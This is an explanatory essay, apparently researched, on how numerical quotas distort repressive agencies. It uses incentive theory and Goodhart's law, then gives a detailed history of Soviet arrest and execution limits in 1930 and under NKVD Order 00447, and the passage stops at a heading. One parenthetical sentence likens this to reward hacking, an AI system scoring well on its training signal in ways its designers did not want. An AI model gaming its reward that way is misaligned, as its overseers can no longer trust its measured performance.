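# Quotas and Proxy Metrics in Agencies of Repression

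## Why rulers give enforcers numerical targets, and how targets go wrong

Agencies of repression are the police forces, security services and party bodies that a government uses to find and remove its opponents. Several governments have given them numerical targets. The Soviet leadership set regional figures for executions and camp sentences in the 1930s, Mao Zedong's government used execution ratios in the early 1950s, and officials in Xinjiang, in north-west China, had detention targets from 2017. A quota here is the number of people whom an enforcer's superiors expect him to arrest, kill, detain or flag. Quotas affect the choice of victims and can work against the ruler who sets them. Software now does part of the selecting, which raises the question of whether it would carry out a ruler's wishes more closely than officers have.

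A ruler who wants to remove hidden opponents has trouble finding them, because they try to look like everybody else and because the more people fear the police, the less they admit to grievances. Repression therefore reduces the information it depends on, a problem political economists call the dictator's dilemma. (A harsher ruler is not necessarily less secure, because the same police can break up a conspiracy before it spreads.) Because he lacks this information, the ruler leaves the search to officers who know the district. He can count the arrests they make, but he cannot tell how well they are searching.

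Economists call the ruler the principal, who assigns a task, and the officer the agent, who carries it out with knowledge the principal lacks. Slippage is the difference between what the principal wants and what the agent does. An officer may be idle, settle grudges, take bribes or build up his own power. Dragu and Przeworski (2018) modelled two such temptations in *Preventive Repression*: "politics", where the security agency gains influence at the ruler's expense, and "corruption", where it enriches itself without reducing what the ruler takes. In their model, the ruler is more likely to survive, and even the agency is better off, when there is no opportunity for corruption. A ruler therefore has reason to want a way to check on his police that doesn't rely on their word.

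An arrest count looks like such a check. It is a proxy, a countable stand-in for an aim nobody can observe directly. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of English health targets that draws on Soviet experience, describe the method: the controller sets measurable results in advance, monitors them, and attaches consequences to the measurements. They think any complex system needs some kind of indirect control. A clear figure can also appeal to the agent, who might otherwise face conflicting, half-stated orders that he cannot satisfy. In the Soviet police archives, the planning of terror resembles the planning of factory output, according to Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007) in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, and police chiefs answered for their figures as factory managers did for theirs.

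### Effort follows the measured task

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gives the standard account of how targets go wrong. In most earlier models, the agent had one job, and the question was how far his pay should depend on results. In theirs, he has several jobs and limited attention to divide among them. For example, a schoolteacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores works harder at the basic skills in the test, partly by spending less time on curiosity, writing and speech, which the test doesn't measure.

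In the simplest version, the agent divides his effort between an unmeasured task, t₁, and a measured one, t₂. How much he minds the work depends only on his total effort, and up to a certain total he does not mind it at all. The principal sees a result x, which depends on t₂, and pays a wage of b + ax, where b is fixed pay and a is the bonus per unit of x. Both tasks are useful, but if t₁ is zero, the principal gets nothing of value however large t₂ is.

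If the bonus is positive, the agent earns money for an hour on the measured task and none for an equally tiring hour on the unmeasured one, t₁, so he drops t₁ entirely and the principal is left with nothing. With no bonus, the agent doesn't mind how he divides the hours he is willing to work, and will divide them as the principal asks. A negative bonus makes him abandon the measured task instead. The best contract is therefore a flat wage.

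For a police officer, t₁ is finding out whether a suspect is an opponent and t₂ is making arrests. If his career depends on arrests, he has no reason to spend a week establishing that a suspect is harmless, because he would make one arrest fewer. The model implies that the ruler should drop the quota and tell the officer what he wants. But this assumes that the officer will do some honest work unrewarded, which a ruler who suspects his police of idleness or sympathy with the enemy will not believe. It also assumes that arrests without investigation are useless to the ruler. If he wants to frighten the population or clear out a whole social group, careless arrests are of some use to him, and the case against the quota weakens.

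Another remedy in the model is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a principal should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, and reserve strong incentives for the first. Ordinary policing has a similar split when a judge with no arrest target can refuse a warrant, though a ruler who wants quick results tends to see that judge as an obstacle.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

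The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a related failure in monetary policy. Britain adopted a new approach in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of operating it troublesome. Central banks in those years targeted whichever measure of money had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed as a law that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers try to use it as a means of control (repeated in Goodhart, 2006).

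In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central-banking blog, Charles Goodhart calls his law a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper theory. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart also makes a point that matters for police hierarchies: authorities who have set a target often want to show success, and may let manipulation pass when they notice it.

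Campbell's law is named after the American psychologist Donald T. Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes. He wrote in the 1970s that the more heavily decisions depend on a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to damage the activity it was supposed to track. The law covers damage to the work itself, as well as the link between the number and the aim that concerned Goodhart. One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that a police force solves. Some American forces under pressure to raise it delayed recording complaints until they had solved them. Some also helped burglars get lighter sentences in return for confessing to more old burglaries, very probably including some they had not committed.

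Arrests of political opponents are open to both kinds of failure. Before anyone sets a quota, a rise in arrests may tell the ruler something about opposition in a district. Afterwards it tells him mainly about the quota. (AI developers know a close relative as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training signal in ways its designers did not want.)

### Four distortions

Gaming means improving the measured number in ways that don't serve the aim behind it, or that harm that aim. The mildest form is choosing easy cases. When managers rated employment office staff by the number of people they placed in work, the staff concentrated on the clients who needed least help. For a policeman, the easy case is someone who already has a file, a known address and no powerful friends, while catching a capable conspirator may take weeks.

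An enforcer with a target to meet can invent cases. He can force a bystander to confess to being an enemy, and if the confession names ten accomplices, he has ten more people to arrest. Making the number verifiable does not necessarily help. In Vietnam the American military replaced inflated estimates of enemy casualties with a count of bodies left on the battlefield, so that somebody could check the figure. Commanders then came under pressure to produce bodies, and in a guerrilla war they could report dead villagers as fighters.

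Threshold targets instead lead units below the line to rush to reach it and units above it to let their performance slip. Bevan and Hood recount how a voter confronted the British prime minister, Tony Blair, in 2005 over a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, which had made it impossible in many places to book further ahead. Police who are short of a monthly arrest target have reason to round people up in the last week, and those who have already met it have reason to leave a promising lead alone.

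The ratchet effect arises when each new target is based on the last result. Soviet factory managers learned to hide how much they could produce. The economist Alec Nove, quoted by Bevan and Hood, wrote that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". An officer who expects to be promoted, or arrested himself, before the next target is set has much less reason to hold back, and his successor inherits the higher target. Giving all units the same target weakens the ratchet effect but increases the crowding of results around the threshold, while basing targets on each unit's past results does the reverse.

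Targets can go wrong in this way even if few officers are dishonest at the start. Bevan and Hood expect honest officials to begin gaming too once they learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

### Ceilings and floors

A figure can be a ceiling (arrest no more than 1,000) or a floor (arrest at least 1,000). In a district with 200 opponents, an officer can stop at 200 if the figure is a true ceiling, but has to find another 800 people to arrest if it is a floor.

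Whether an officer treats a target as a ceiling or a floor depends on which error is punished more heavily, not on the wording of the order. The figure is a ceiling if his superiors punish him for exceeding it and accept a low total, but a floor if they take a low total as a sign of idleness or disloyalty. In the second case, if he can also ask for a larger allowance, very little limits the number. A ruler who cannot see who his opponents are may turn a target into a floor without intending to, because a quiet district and a lazy officer produce the same low number, and punishing low numbers punishes the officer in either case.

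Soviet officials called the regional figures "limits", formally meaning ceilings. Gregory and colleagues report that Moscow refused regional requests for higher limits in 1930 but invited such requests in Order 00447, the 1937 police order for mass arrests and executions.

### What a quota does to precision

Precision is the share of selected people who belong to the category sought. A district of 100,000 people might have 200 real opponents and a police quota of 1,000 arrests. Even if the police can identify every opponent, they must also arrest 800 people they know to be harmless. Precision is therefore at most 200 divided by 1,000, or 20 per cent, and better detective work cannot raise it. If the police exceed the quota and make 1,500 arrests, the maximum drops to about 13 per cent.

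Actual detection is imperfect, and it does badly when the people sought are rare. Gregory and colleagues give a formula for this. Let α be the share of opponents in the population and ρ the probability that the police classify any given person correctly. Among the people they label as enemies, the share of real ones is

precision = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α)).

The first term in the denominator represents opponents correctly labelled, and the second represents harmless people wrongly labelled. In the district α is 0.002, so the second group is much larger than the first.

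Their model also gives the number of arrests a calculating ruler would want. He expects a revolt if the share of opponents exceeds a threshold θ, so he removes labelled people until the share falls to θ. To do this, he must arrest a fraction (α − θ) / (precision − θ) of the population. The table applies both formulas to the district, for a ruler who will tolerate one opponent per 1,000 people.

| People classified correctly | Labelled as enemies | Real opponents among them | Precision | Arrests the ruler wants |
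|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,160 | 180 | 1.8% | about 5,980 |
| 99% | 1,196 | 198 | 16.6% | about 610 |
| 99.9% | about 300 | about 200 | 66.7% | about 150 |

If the police are right nine times in ten, the ruler seizes nearly 6,000 people to remove about 106 opponents. *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011), the published version of the model, draws the general conclusion that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not enemies. The police in this model have no careers or quotas and only sort people, with errors. A high proportion of innocent victims therefore does not prove slippage, since the ruler may have accepted it in advance. The model does hold the number of opponents fixed, which favors the ruler because it excludes people who turn against the regime after the police take a relative.

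The bottom row shows the effect of a quota. Police with that level of accuracy flag about 300 people, so to meet a quota of 1,000 they have to take about 700 more whom they have just classified as harmless.

### Why the ruler does not hear about mistakes

Ordinary public offices use proxies too, but the people they deal with can complain. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, treats complaints as a primary means of overseeing officials, but one that may lead them to give in to bad demands to avoid trouble. His *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* presents evidence that Los Angeles police officers similarly responded to closer oversight by doing less crime-fighting to avoid investigations. After the reforms that followed the city's Rampart police scandal, arrests relative to crimes fell by 40 per cent, according to a summary of his later work by the Becker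 Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. That figure doesn't show how many of the missing arrests would have been good ones, but it suggests that officers make far fewer arrests when somebody can hold an arrest against them.

Victims of repression have no such hold. The dead cannot complain, and a prisoner's complaint usually goes to the agency holding him. Even a ruler who read it would learn little, because a real opponent and an innocent neighbour would both say they were innocent. An officer therefore risks very little by arresting the wrong person, but may risk a great deal by arresting too few people.

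Outsiders could supply some of the missing information. *Organizing coercion in authoritarian Chile* (2001), a dissertation on the military regime of 1973 to 1990, distinguishes internal monitoring, which a ruler does from within his own organisation, from external monitoring, which relies on sources outside his direct control. A free press would be one such source, but rulers often shut it down. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on dictatorships, Egorov and Sonin (2026) list media restrictions among the common patterns and note that these restrictions reduce bureaucratic efficiency.

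Honest inspectors would not fully solve the problem either. An inspector can weigh a factory's nails, but there is rarely an independent record of who was an enemy to check arrests against. The evidence against a prisoner is often a file or a confession that the arresting agency itself produced. Later events seldom show whether the arrests were needed. If a district stays quiet after 1,000 arrests, the arrests may have prevented an uprising, or no one may have been planning one.

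Bevan and Hood point out that a report of targets met is consistent with several different situations. All may be well, or the agents may have neglected whatever nobody measured, met the target while defeating its purpose, or falsified the data. English health officials had patients and semi-independent inspectors to help them find out which had happened, but a ruler who receives a report of 1,000 arrests has to rely mostly on paperwork from the officers who made them.

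## How the Soviet limits on executions and arrests were set, raised and exceeded, 1930 to 1938

The Soviet leadership set regional limits for a campaign against the kulaks in 1930, seven years before the much larger operation of the Great Terror. Kulaks were officially the richer peasants, but the authorities also applied the word to many others who resisted collective farming. On 27 December 1929 Stalin announced that the party would liquidate the kulaks as a class. By then, several regional party committees had already begun seizing kulak property and exiling families. *The Role of the OGPU in Dekulakization, Mass Deportations, and Special Resettlement* (Viola, 2000) describes how Moscow and its security police, the OGPU, drew up their plans while the campaign was already under way in the provinces.

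On 30 January 1930 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, divided the kulaks into three categories. It told the OGPU to send 60,000 people in the first category to concentration camps or, in certain cases, to shoot them, and to deport 150,000 households in the second to remote regions. Local authorities were to resettle the third category closer to home. Most regions received a range for the first category, such as 3,000 to 4,000 people in the Middle Volga and 6,000 to 8,000 in the North Caucasus and Dagestan, while Ukraine had a flat 15,000. The lower ends of the ranges add up to 49,000 and the upper ends to 60,000, so the national figure was the sum of the regional maximums.

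Some regions wanted to exile more people than planned. The OGPU's chief in the Urals planned to exile 5,000 local families and asked to raise the number to 15,000. Officials there worked under the slogan that it was better to overcount kulaks than to undercount them. On 5 February a senior OGPU official, Messing, ordered the regional chiefs not to exceed their figures and to stop competing over numbers of arrests. The party's Central Committee also rebuked provinces for trying to deport more people than planned. Gregory and colleagues quote its statement that it "categorically demands the exact execution" of the January decision. When Leningrad's representative asked at a conference for permission to exile more kulaks, Stalin retorted, "all you want immediately!"

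Despite these refusals, the OGPU counted 140,724 first-category arrests by 15 April and another 142,993 by 1 October, a total of 283,717, or 4.7 times the limit. Even by the OGPU's own classification, only 124,889 of these people, or 44 per cent, were kulaks. The others included clergy, former landlords and various rural "counter-revolutionaries". Genrikh Yagoda, the OGPU's deputy head, wrote an angry note on one February report, asking why his men were arresting priests. Yet less than two weeks earlier, the OGPU had issued instructions that put active members of church councils and sects in the first category.

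Gregory and colleagues give a much smaller overshoot for 1930, with 65,000 people against the planned 60,000. They count people the OGPU had sent to camps or executed by May, whereas Viola counts arrests up to October, so the figures do not necessarily conflict. The refusals of higher figures date from the first weeks of the campaign, so they are poor evidence of what Moscow thought about that summer's arrests.

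The OGPU had deported 99,515 families by May, short of the planned 154,000. Officials in the receiving regions had to house and feed the exiles, so they bargained for money or lower targets. Siberian officials asked for 41 to 60 million roubles and refused to cooperate when Moscow turned them down. The OGPU asked officials in the Northern region about taking up to 100,000 families, and they offered to take 50,000 to 70,000. When the region's party committee later tried to cut the number to 30,000, Stalin insisted on at least 50,000.

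### July 1937: the regions name their own figures

The NKVD, the interior ministry that absorbed the OGPU in 1934, ran the next campaign under Nikolai Yezhov. By 1937 many of the deported kulaks had served their terms or run away. In April Yezhov sent Stalin fairly traditional proposals on crime, including up to three more years in camp for prisoners who had not reformed. Stalin soon went far beyond these proposals, as Jansen and Petrov (2002) point out in *The Great Terror*, a chapter of their biography of Yezhov.

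On 2 July the Politburo adopted a decision on "anti-Soviet elements". The next day Stalin sent a telegram telling regional party and police chiefs to register all the kulaks and criminals who had returned home, so that troikas could have the most hostile of them shot at once. A troika was a three-man panel, usually the regional NKVD chief, party secretary and prosecutor, that sentenced people without a trial. The regions had five days to propose troika members and report how many people they would put in the first category, for execution, and how many in the second, for camps or prison.

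Stalin had asked for numbers without suggesting any, so each chief had to judge what would satisfy him. On 8 July Mironov, the NKVD chief in Western Siberia, reported 10,924 people in the first category, for execution, and 15,036 in the second. (He gave the total as 25,944, but the two figures add up to 25,960.) Two days later Nikita Khrushchev, then the party leader in Moscow, reported 8,500 and 32,805. The first category made up 42 per cent of the people reported in Western Siberia and 21 per cent in Moscow. The difference suggests that the chiefs had no common standard for assigning people to the categories.

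The Politburo approved figures and troikas in thirteen decisions between 5 and 31 July, while Yezhov and his deputy, Mikhail Frinovsky, collected the data and adjusted the limits. Western Siberia and Moscow province both received lower limits than they had requested. Western Siberia's were 5,000 executions and 12,000 camp sentences. Moscow province's were 5,000 executions and 30,000 camp sentences, according to a published excerpt from Yezhov's *Operational Order* (1937).

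Sources differ on the Western Siberian limit. Mironov told his officers on 25 July that they had a limit of 10,800 executions. Jansen and Petrov, who report his speech, and Gregory and colleagues all give 5,000 as the limit in the final order. Mironov spoke five days before Yezhov issued the order, and his figure is close to his own bid, so he was probably quoting a provisional limit that Moscow then cut to 5,000. Paul Gregory, in a separate chapter also titled *The Great Terror*, gives 4,000. This is the least reliable of the three figures, because he also gives 4,000 for Moscow province, where the excerpt from the order has 5,000.

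### The Moscow conference

Yezhov called a meeting in Moscow on 16 July for the NKVD chiefs of the regions where the operation would start first. Nobody left a stenographic record, and much of what historians know comes from two participants who described it under interrogation in 1939, after their own arrests.

One of them, Mironov, testified that Yezhov threatened chiefs guilty of "operational inertness", including those of Omsk, Krasnoyarsk and the mid-Volga region, and that within days the NKVD arrested four to six of the men Yezhov had criticised. He said the rest went home very depressed. Another officer, who had heard the story from his superior, said that the Omsk chief, Salyn, had dared to protest against the quotas and that the NKVD arrested him at the conference itself.

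Jansen and Petrov compared these stories with the dates of the arrests, and the details don't fit. Salyn lost his post on 23 July but remained free until at least 10 August. The NKVD arrested neither the chief of Krasnoyarsk nor the chief of the mid-Volga region in 1937, and both were promoted to the central apparatus that autumn. But it did arrest the chiefs of Voronezh and Chelyabinsk shortly before the meeting and those of Saratov and Kirov shortly after it. The men at the meeting had good reason to worry, even if Mironov was wrong about whom Yezhov punished and why.

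Uspensky of Orenburg remembered more zeal and less fear than Mironov did. He said the chiefs tried to outdo one another with gigantic numbers, and that Yezhov told them to "beat, destroy without sorting out" and said the deaths of some innocent people were inevitable. Two other sources report Yezhov saying that shooting an extra thousand people would be no great matter. Mironov and Uspensky were prisoners of an agency that routinely used torture, and by 1939 both had an interest in blaming Yezhov, who had fallen from power. Their disagreement about the mood may not matter much, because a chief who feared looking inactive and a chief who wanted to impress would both have reported a large number.

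Yezhov and Frinovsky also went through the proposed figures with each chief. When Mironov said that the evidence against some suspects in a separate case was unconvincing, Yezhov told him to act more boldly. At his own meeting in Novosibirsk on 25 July, Mironov told local officers that they could go beyond 10,800 and arrest even 20,000 people, because the selection could come later. He told each sector head to find a place for the shootings and burials. If it was in a wood, the sector head's men were to cut the turf off first and lay it back over the grave.

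### What Order 00447 laid down

Yezhov issued Order 00447 on 30 July 1937, and the Politburo confirmed it the next day. *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (Orton, 2023) gives a nearly complete text. The targets were former kulaks who had returned or escaped, members of banned parties, veterans of the anti-Bolshevik armies, tsarist officials, clergy and members of religious sects, and common criminals such as horse thieves and smugglers. They included people already in prisons and camps. Most of the definitions required that the person still be engaged in anti-Soviet or criminal activity, but Yezhov did not define that activity. The NKVD was to shoot the most active enemies, who made up the first category. It was to send the second category, the "less active but nonetheless hostile", to a camp or prison for eight to ten years.

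Each region divided its territory into sectors and formed an operational group for each. The head of each group collected compromising material on local people and drew up a list for arrest, which the regional NKVD chief approved. Ordinary law also required a prosecutor's permission. On 7 August the Soviet Union's chief prosecutor, Andrei Vyshinsky, told his subordinates that he did not require legal procedure or prior approval of arrests.

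After the arrest, the group investigated the case in what Yezhov called a "swift and simplified manner". It had to uncover all the prisoner's criminal connections, which gave it further names to pursue. It then sent a thin file to the troika. The prisoner did not appear, had no defender and could not appeal. The troika could confirm the proposed category or move the prisoner into the other one. The Leningrad troika condemned 658 people to death on 9 October 1937. The group that had chosen and interrogated the prisoner usually also carried out the execution, in secret. The region reported its results to Moscow by telegraph about every five days.

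No official who handled a case had a reason to reject it. The troika's chairman was normally the regional NKVD chief, who had approved the arrest list and answered to Yezhov for the region's total. The party secretary and the prosecutor also sat on the troika, but Gregory describes them as extras in most cases, and the NKVD arrested a number of them as the terror went on.

The order gave limits for 64 regions and one for the camps. Moscow province had the highest, 35,000 people to be executed or imprisoned, while small territories such as Komi had a few hundred. The camps were given only an execution limit, 10,000, because their inmates were already prisoners. The limits add up to 75,950 executions and 193,000 camp or prison sentences. The published excerpt prints totals of 72,950 and 177,500, but historians who have worked in the archives use the higher pair. Yezhov allowed four months,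 which by Gregory's calculation meant 883 executions and 2,240 sentences of imprisonment every working day.

The second category also needed trains and camps. The Politburo set aside 75 million roubles for the operation, a third of it for rail fares, and told the forestry commissariat to hand over woodland for new camps. Yezhov ordered the regions to begin with the first category and to wait for his permission, which he gave on 4 September, before starting on the second.

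### A ceiling that chiefs could ask to raise

Yezhov described the limits as provisional, and on paper they were ceilings that could be changed. He forbade the regional chiefs to exceed them on their own authority, but told those who needed higher figures to send him a request explaining why. He also allowed the chiefs to reduce their numbers and to move people between the categories.

The chiefs had other evidence of what Yezhov wanted. They had just heard him attack inertness, and Moscow usually agreed when they asked for higher limits. In October he told the new NKVD chief in Smolensk that he could have any limit he needed, and added, "better too far than not far enough". An official in the Urals could have said the same in 1930, but Moscow was then trying to restrain the regions.

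Gregory notes that factory managers, who habitually hid capacity, rarely asked for higher plans, while Yezhov and Stalin received a flood of requests for higher limits. He attributes these requests to regional leaders' fear that a chief who did not ask would look inactive, or even like an enemy himself.

The nature of the work probably mattered too. A factory manager who accepted a higher plan had to find more steel and workers, and the ratchet effect raised his target the following year. A police chief could take names from existing NKVD registers, and his officers could force confessions. The operation was also due to finish in four months, so he had no later target to keep down. The Siberian and Northern officials who had bargained over deportees in 1930 were closer to the factory manager's position because they had to supply something scarce.

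### Limits and sentences compared

The historians Junge and Binner compiled the fullest accounts of the operation's numbers, which Gregory and colleagues reproduce. The table separates the increases the Politburo approved from those the NKVD approved on its own.

| | First category (execution) | Second category (camp or prison) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in the order, 30 July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 | 268,950 |
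| Politburo increases, August 1937 to November 1938 | 150,500 | 33,250 | 183,750 |
| Increases by the NKVD alone | 129,655 | 170,960 | 300,615 |
| Total approved | 356,105 | 397,210 | 753,315 |
| Actual sentences | 386,798 | 380,599 | 767,397 |

The troikas condemned 5.1 times as many people to death as Yezhov had planned in July 1937 and sent about twice as many to camps and prisons. Death sentences made up 50 per cent of the total, compared with the planned 28 per cent.

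The excess is much smaller when measured against the approved totals. Death sentences exceeded approvals by 30,693, or 8.6 per cent, while camp and prison sentences fell 16,611 short, or 4.2 per cent. The troikas exceeded the combined total by 1.9 per cent. Overfulfilment in this operation nearly always meant using up a limit and asking for a larger one, rather than breaking it. About nine in ten of the executions beyond the original plan had approval at some level.

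Part of the remaining excess may also have been within the rules. The order let troikas move prisoners from the second category to the first, and each move would add one execution and remove one camp sentence. If such moves caused the whole shortfall in the second category, they would account for a little over half of the unapproved death sentences, but national totals cannot confirm that they did. Another possible explanation, from Gregory and colleagues, is that regions carried out executions before they were approved, and were left with unapproved killings when Stalin suddenly closed the operation in November 1938. Jansen and Petrov think that real breaches were exceptional and that most regions kept strictly to their limits.

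Executions made up 82 per cent of the Politburo's increases to the limits but 43 per cent of the NKVD's own. It is unclear how many of the NKVD's increases Stalin had personally agreed to, and historians' answers depend on who they think was driving the operation.

The 386,798 death sentences under Order 00447 equal about 57 per cent of the roughly 681,000 executions in the whole terror of 1937 and 1938, which included the campaigns against national minorities and the cases that went through courts. Gregory's chapter wrongly attributes all 681,000 to the order. Some estimates for the period are higher. *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*, from The Dmitriev Affair, uses the work of the historian Nicolas Werth, who puts all executions over sixteen months at about 800,000.

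### How three regions went past their limits

The Politburo began raising the limits within weeks. Between 28 August and 15 December 1937, it added almost 22,500 executions and 16,800 camp sentences in response to regional requests. On 31 January 1938 it added another 57,200 people, 48,000 of them for execution. Between February and August it added nearly 90,000 more, including 30,000 for Ukraine in a single decision. The deadline moved from December to March, and in some places the troikas kept working until the autumn.

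Western Siberia used up its limit early. By the beginning of October, Mironov's officers and their colleagues had arrested more than 25,000 people, against a combined limit of 17,000 for both categories. The troika had sentenced almost 14,000 of them to death, nearly three times the limit of 5,000 and well above the 10,924 Mironov had proposed in July. Officers there later learned that their province ranked second in the country for liquidating enemies of the people. One of them recalled that the mood "reached ecstasy".

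Omsk began with a limit of 1,000 executions and 2,500 camp sentences. Salyn, the NKVD chief who supposedly objected to quotas, was gone before the operation started. Stalin then gave permission to raise the execution limit from 1,000 to 8,000. On 10 December 1937 a later NKVD chief, Valukhin, informed Yezhov that the troika had condemned 11,050 people in the first category (execution) and 5,004 in the second (camp). He asked Yezhov to approve the 50 first-category sentences that exceeded the limit.

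The limit must therefore have risen to 11,000 by then, eleven times the original figure. Valukhin evidently took it seriously for accounting purposes, since he wanted it to cover every death sentence, but it does not seem to have restrained anybody in Omsk. The troika had already condemned the 50 when he wrote, and Moscow kept agreeing to more. It allowed Omsk another 3,000 executions in January 1938, and the Omsk NKVD requested a further 1,000 that May.

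The Politburo ordered the January increase in a resolution that the Bukovsky Archive has translated as *Dealing with "Anti-Soviet Elements"*. It set new limits for 22 regions and republics and required the troikas everywhere else to finish by 15 February. Gorky, a region on the Volga, was not among the 22. Late on 4 February its party secretary, Yuly Kaganovich, sent Stalin and Yezhov a coded telegram, which the archive has published as *Great Terror in Gorky Region*.

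Kaganovich reported that the troika had finished its work, sentencing 9,600 people within the region's limit, and that the region still had up to 9,000 anti-Soviet elements on its registers. He asked for another 3,000 executions and 2,000 second-category sentences, and for an extension until 20 March. After six months of arrests, Gorky had almost as many registered enemies left as it had already sentenced. Stalin could have taken this as proof that the danger was as great as he feared, but the figures would look the same if officials could register new enemies as fast as the troika sentenced the old ones. He could not have told from the telegram which explanation was right.

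Gorky may well have received the increase Kaganovich requested. The regional figures in the January resolution add up to 45,000 executions and 7,200 camp sentences, but Jansen and Petrov give totals of 48,000 and 9,200 for that round. The differences, 3,000 executions and 2,000 camp sentences, are exactly the numbers he requested. This could be a coincidence, but a late addition for Gorky would explain it.

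### The national operations, which had no limits

While the troikas were carrying out Order 00447, the NKVD also ran campaigns against people with supposed links to hostile foreign states. These national operations targeted Germans, Poles, Latvians, Finns, Greeks and several other groups, as well as railway workers who had returned from Harbin in Manchuria. Moscow set no numerical limits for them, and regional chiefs could arrest as many people as they liked.

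The procedure was also different. The regional NKVD chief and prosecutor sorted the prisoners into the two categories and sent Moscow short case summaries bound into albums. Yezhov and Vyshinsky, or their deputies, confirmed the sentences. The albums piled up, some regions waited months for an answer, and in September 1938 the Politburo handed the remaining cases to special regional troikas.

| | Order 00447 | National operations |
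|---|---|---|
| Regional limits | Yes | None |
| Death sentences | 386,798 | 247,157 |
| Camp or prison sentences | 380,599 | 88,356 |
| Share of death sentences | 50% | 74% |

The national operations, which had no limits, were much harsher than the operation under Order 00447, which suggests that the limits were not the main cause of the killing. The limits may even have held executions down. Under Order 00447, a chief who wanted to shoot more people needed permission to enlarge the first category (those to be shot), while in the national operations he could put as many prisoners as he liked into it, subject to a signature in Moscow.

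But the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of limits, because too much else differed. Stalin expected a war and saw people with foreign ties as potential spies, so he may have wanted a higher share of them dead however the operations were run. He wrote "Very good!" on a report about the Polish operation and told Yezhov to keep digging. The sentencing procedures also differed, and Order 00447 covered ordinary thieves as well as political suspects. The share of death sentences varied among the national operations too. It was about 79 per cent in the Polish one and higher in the Greek, Finnish and Estonian ones, while the NKVD deported most of those it arrested in the Afghan and Iranian operations. None of these operations had limits, so something else must explain the variation.

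The officers were still under pressure to produce results. The same regional chiefs ran both kinds of operation at once, and the July arrests of their colleagues were fresh in their minds. They had deadlines, and within a month of the start of the Polish operation Yezhov was urging them to close cases faster. The lack of a set number therefore did not make it safe for a chief to report few enemies.

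It did not make the police more accurate either. Yezhov's order of 25 July 1937 on the Germans covered German citizens, mainly those working in the defence industry and on the railways. From the autumn the NKVD extended it to Soviet citizens of German nationality, then to former prisoners of war, former employees of German firms and people who had been in contact with a consulate. Nationality was already a crude proxy for disloyalty, and the NKVD did not even keep to it. Only a little over a third of the 55,000 people it condemned in the German operation were Germans.

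## How NKVD officers found enough people to fill the limits

A limit set the number of people a regional chief had to condemn but did not name them. District officers supplied the names, starting with card files. Gregory's *The Great Terror* lists passport and criminal records, and registers of people expelled from the party and of some two million stripped of the vote. Since the early 1920s, the secret police had also catalogued tsarist civil servants, peasant rebels, White soldiers and other suspects. Barry McLoughlin's chapter in *Stalin's Terror* (McLoughlin and McDermott, 2002) describes how these catalogues were used. Khlevniuk (2015) stresses in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up* that Moscow originally planned the operation around such files.

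The first people arrested under Order 00447 were therefore largely those Yezhov had named as targets. In Pirochi, a village in the Moscow region, the NKVD wanted the kulaks who had returned from years of exile. Officers interrogated the chairman of the village council five times in two days, and he named families of kulak origin after they threatened him. The NKVD arrested them a few days before the operation officially began and accused them of a counter-revolutionary conspiracy. The troika sentenced them all to death on 19 August 1937, and executioners shot them the next night at Butovo, the NKVD's execution site outside Moscow.

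In these weeks a kulak background or a criminal record was usually enough. At its first sitting, the troika in Tatarstan dealt with 18 criminals and 12 kulaks and sentenced all but two of them to death. In Voronezh the troika condemned a peasant for saying that people who had worked all summer on the collective farm had nothing to eat in winter.

### When the files ran short

McLoughlin dates the most arbitrary phase to November and December 1937, when officers had filled their original limits and arrested most of the people in their card files. The shortage of names wasn't universal, if officers in Gorky were right when they claimed in February that they still had 9,000 enemies on their registers. In Tomsk and Khakassia, both in Siberia, officers wrote on printed forms how many transport workers, doctors, engineers, peasants or clergy they would arrest, and only then looked for the people.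 The number of sentences in Khakassia rose by two-thirds from November to December. Of the 282 prisoners sentenced to death there in December, the NKVD shot 159 in the last four days of the year, much as a factory rushes to complete its annual plan.

Officers found some of the extra people by stopping them in the street or going door to door. In August, Yezhov's deputy, Frinovsky, told police patrols to stop suspects and check their particulars. The suspects included repeat offenders with no fixed home or useful work, even if they had committed no recent offence. In March 1938, squads in the Siberian town of Bodaibo went door to door with lists of Chinese and Koreans and seized a few more in the street. Their leader reported that only some old men were left, including seven "exposed" spies and smugglers, and that they were too decrepit to be worth the time.

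In Moscow, officers copied foreign-sounding surnames from the registers that housing managers and janitors kept. Stanislav Redens, the city's former NKVD chief, said that his successor, Leonid Zakovsky, arrested 12,500 people in two months, mostly by picking such surnames from the telephone directory. Redens was under arrest when he said this and had reason to make his successor look worse than himself. But he also admitted that colleagues had told him he was falling behind other regions' totals.

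Officers could also fill the limits with people who were already in prison. Police stopped Yakov Trifonov, a 55-year-old collective farmer with a withered arm, when he came to Moscow to visit relatives in November 1937. He had no residence permit, and three days later the Moscow troika gave him five years in a camp. In March 1938 it reopened his case and changed the sentence to death for alleged criminal activities. He was one of 163 disabled prisoners whom the troika resentenced to death that February and March. The main reason seems to have been that the camps would not take them and the prisons were full. The new sentences presumably also helped Zakovsky's department complete the 4,000 execution cases required by 15 March.

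### Kuntsevo, March 1938

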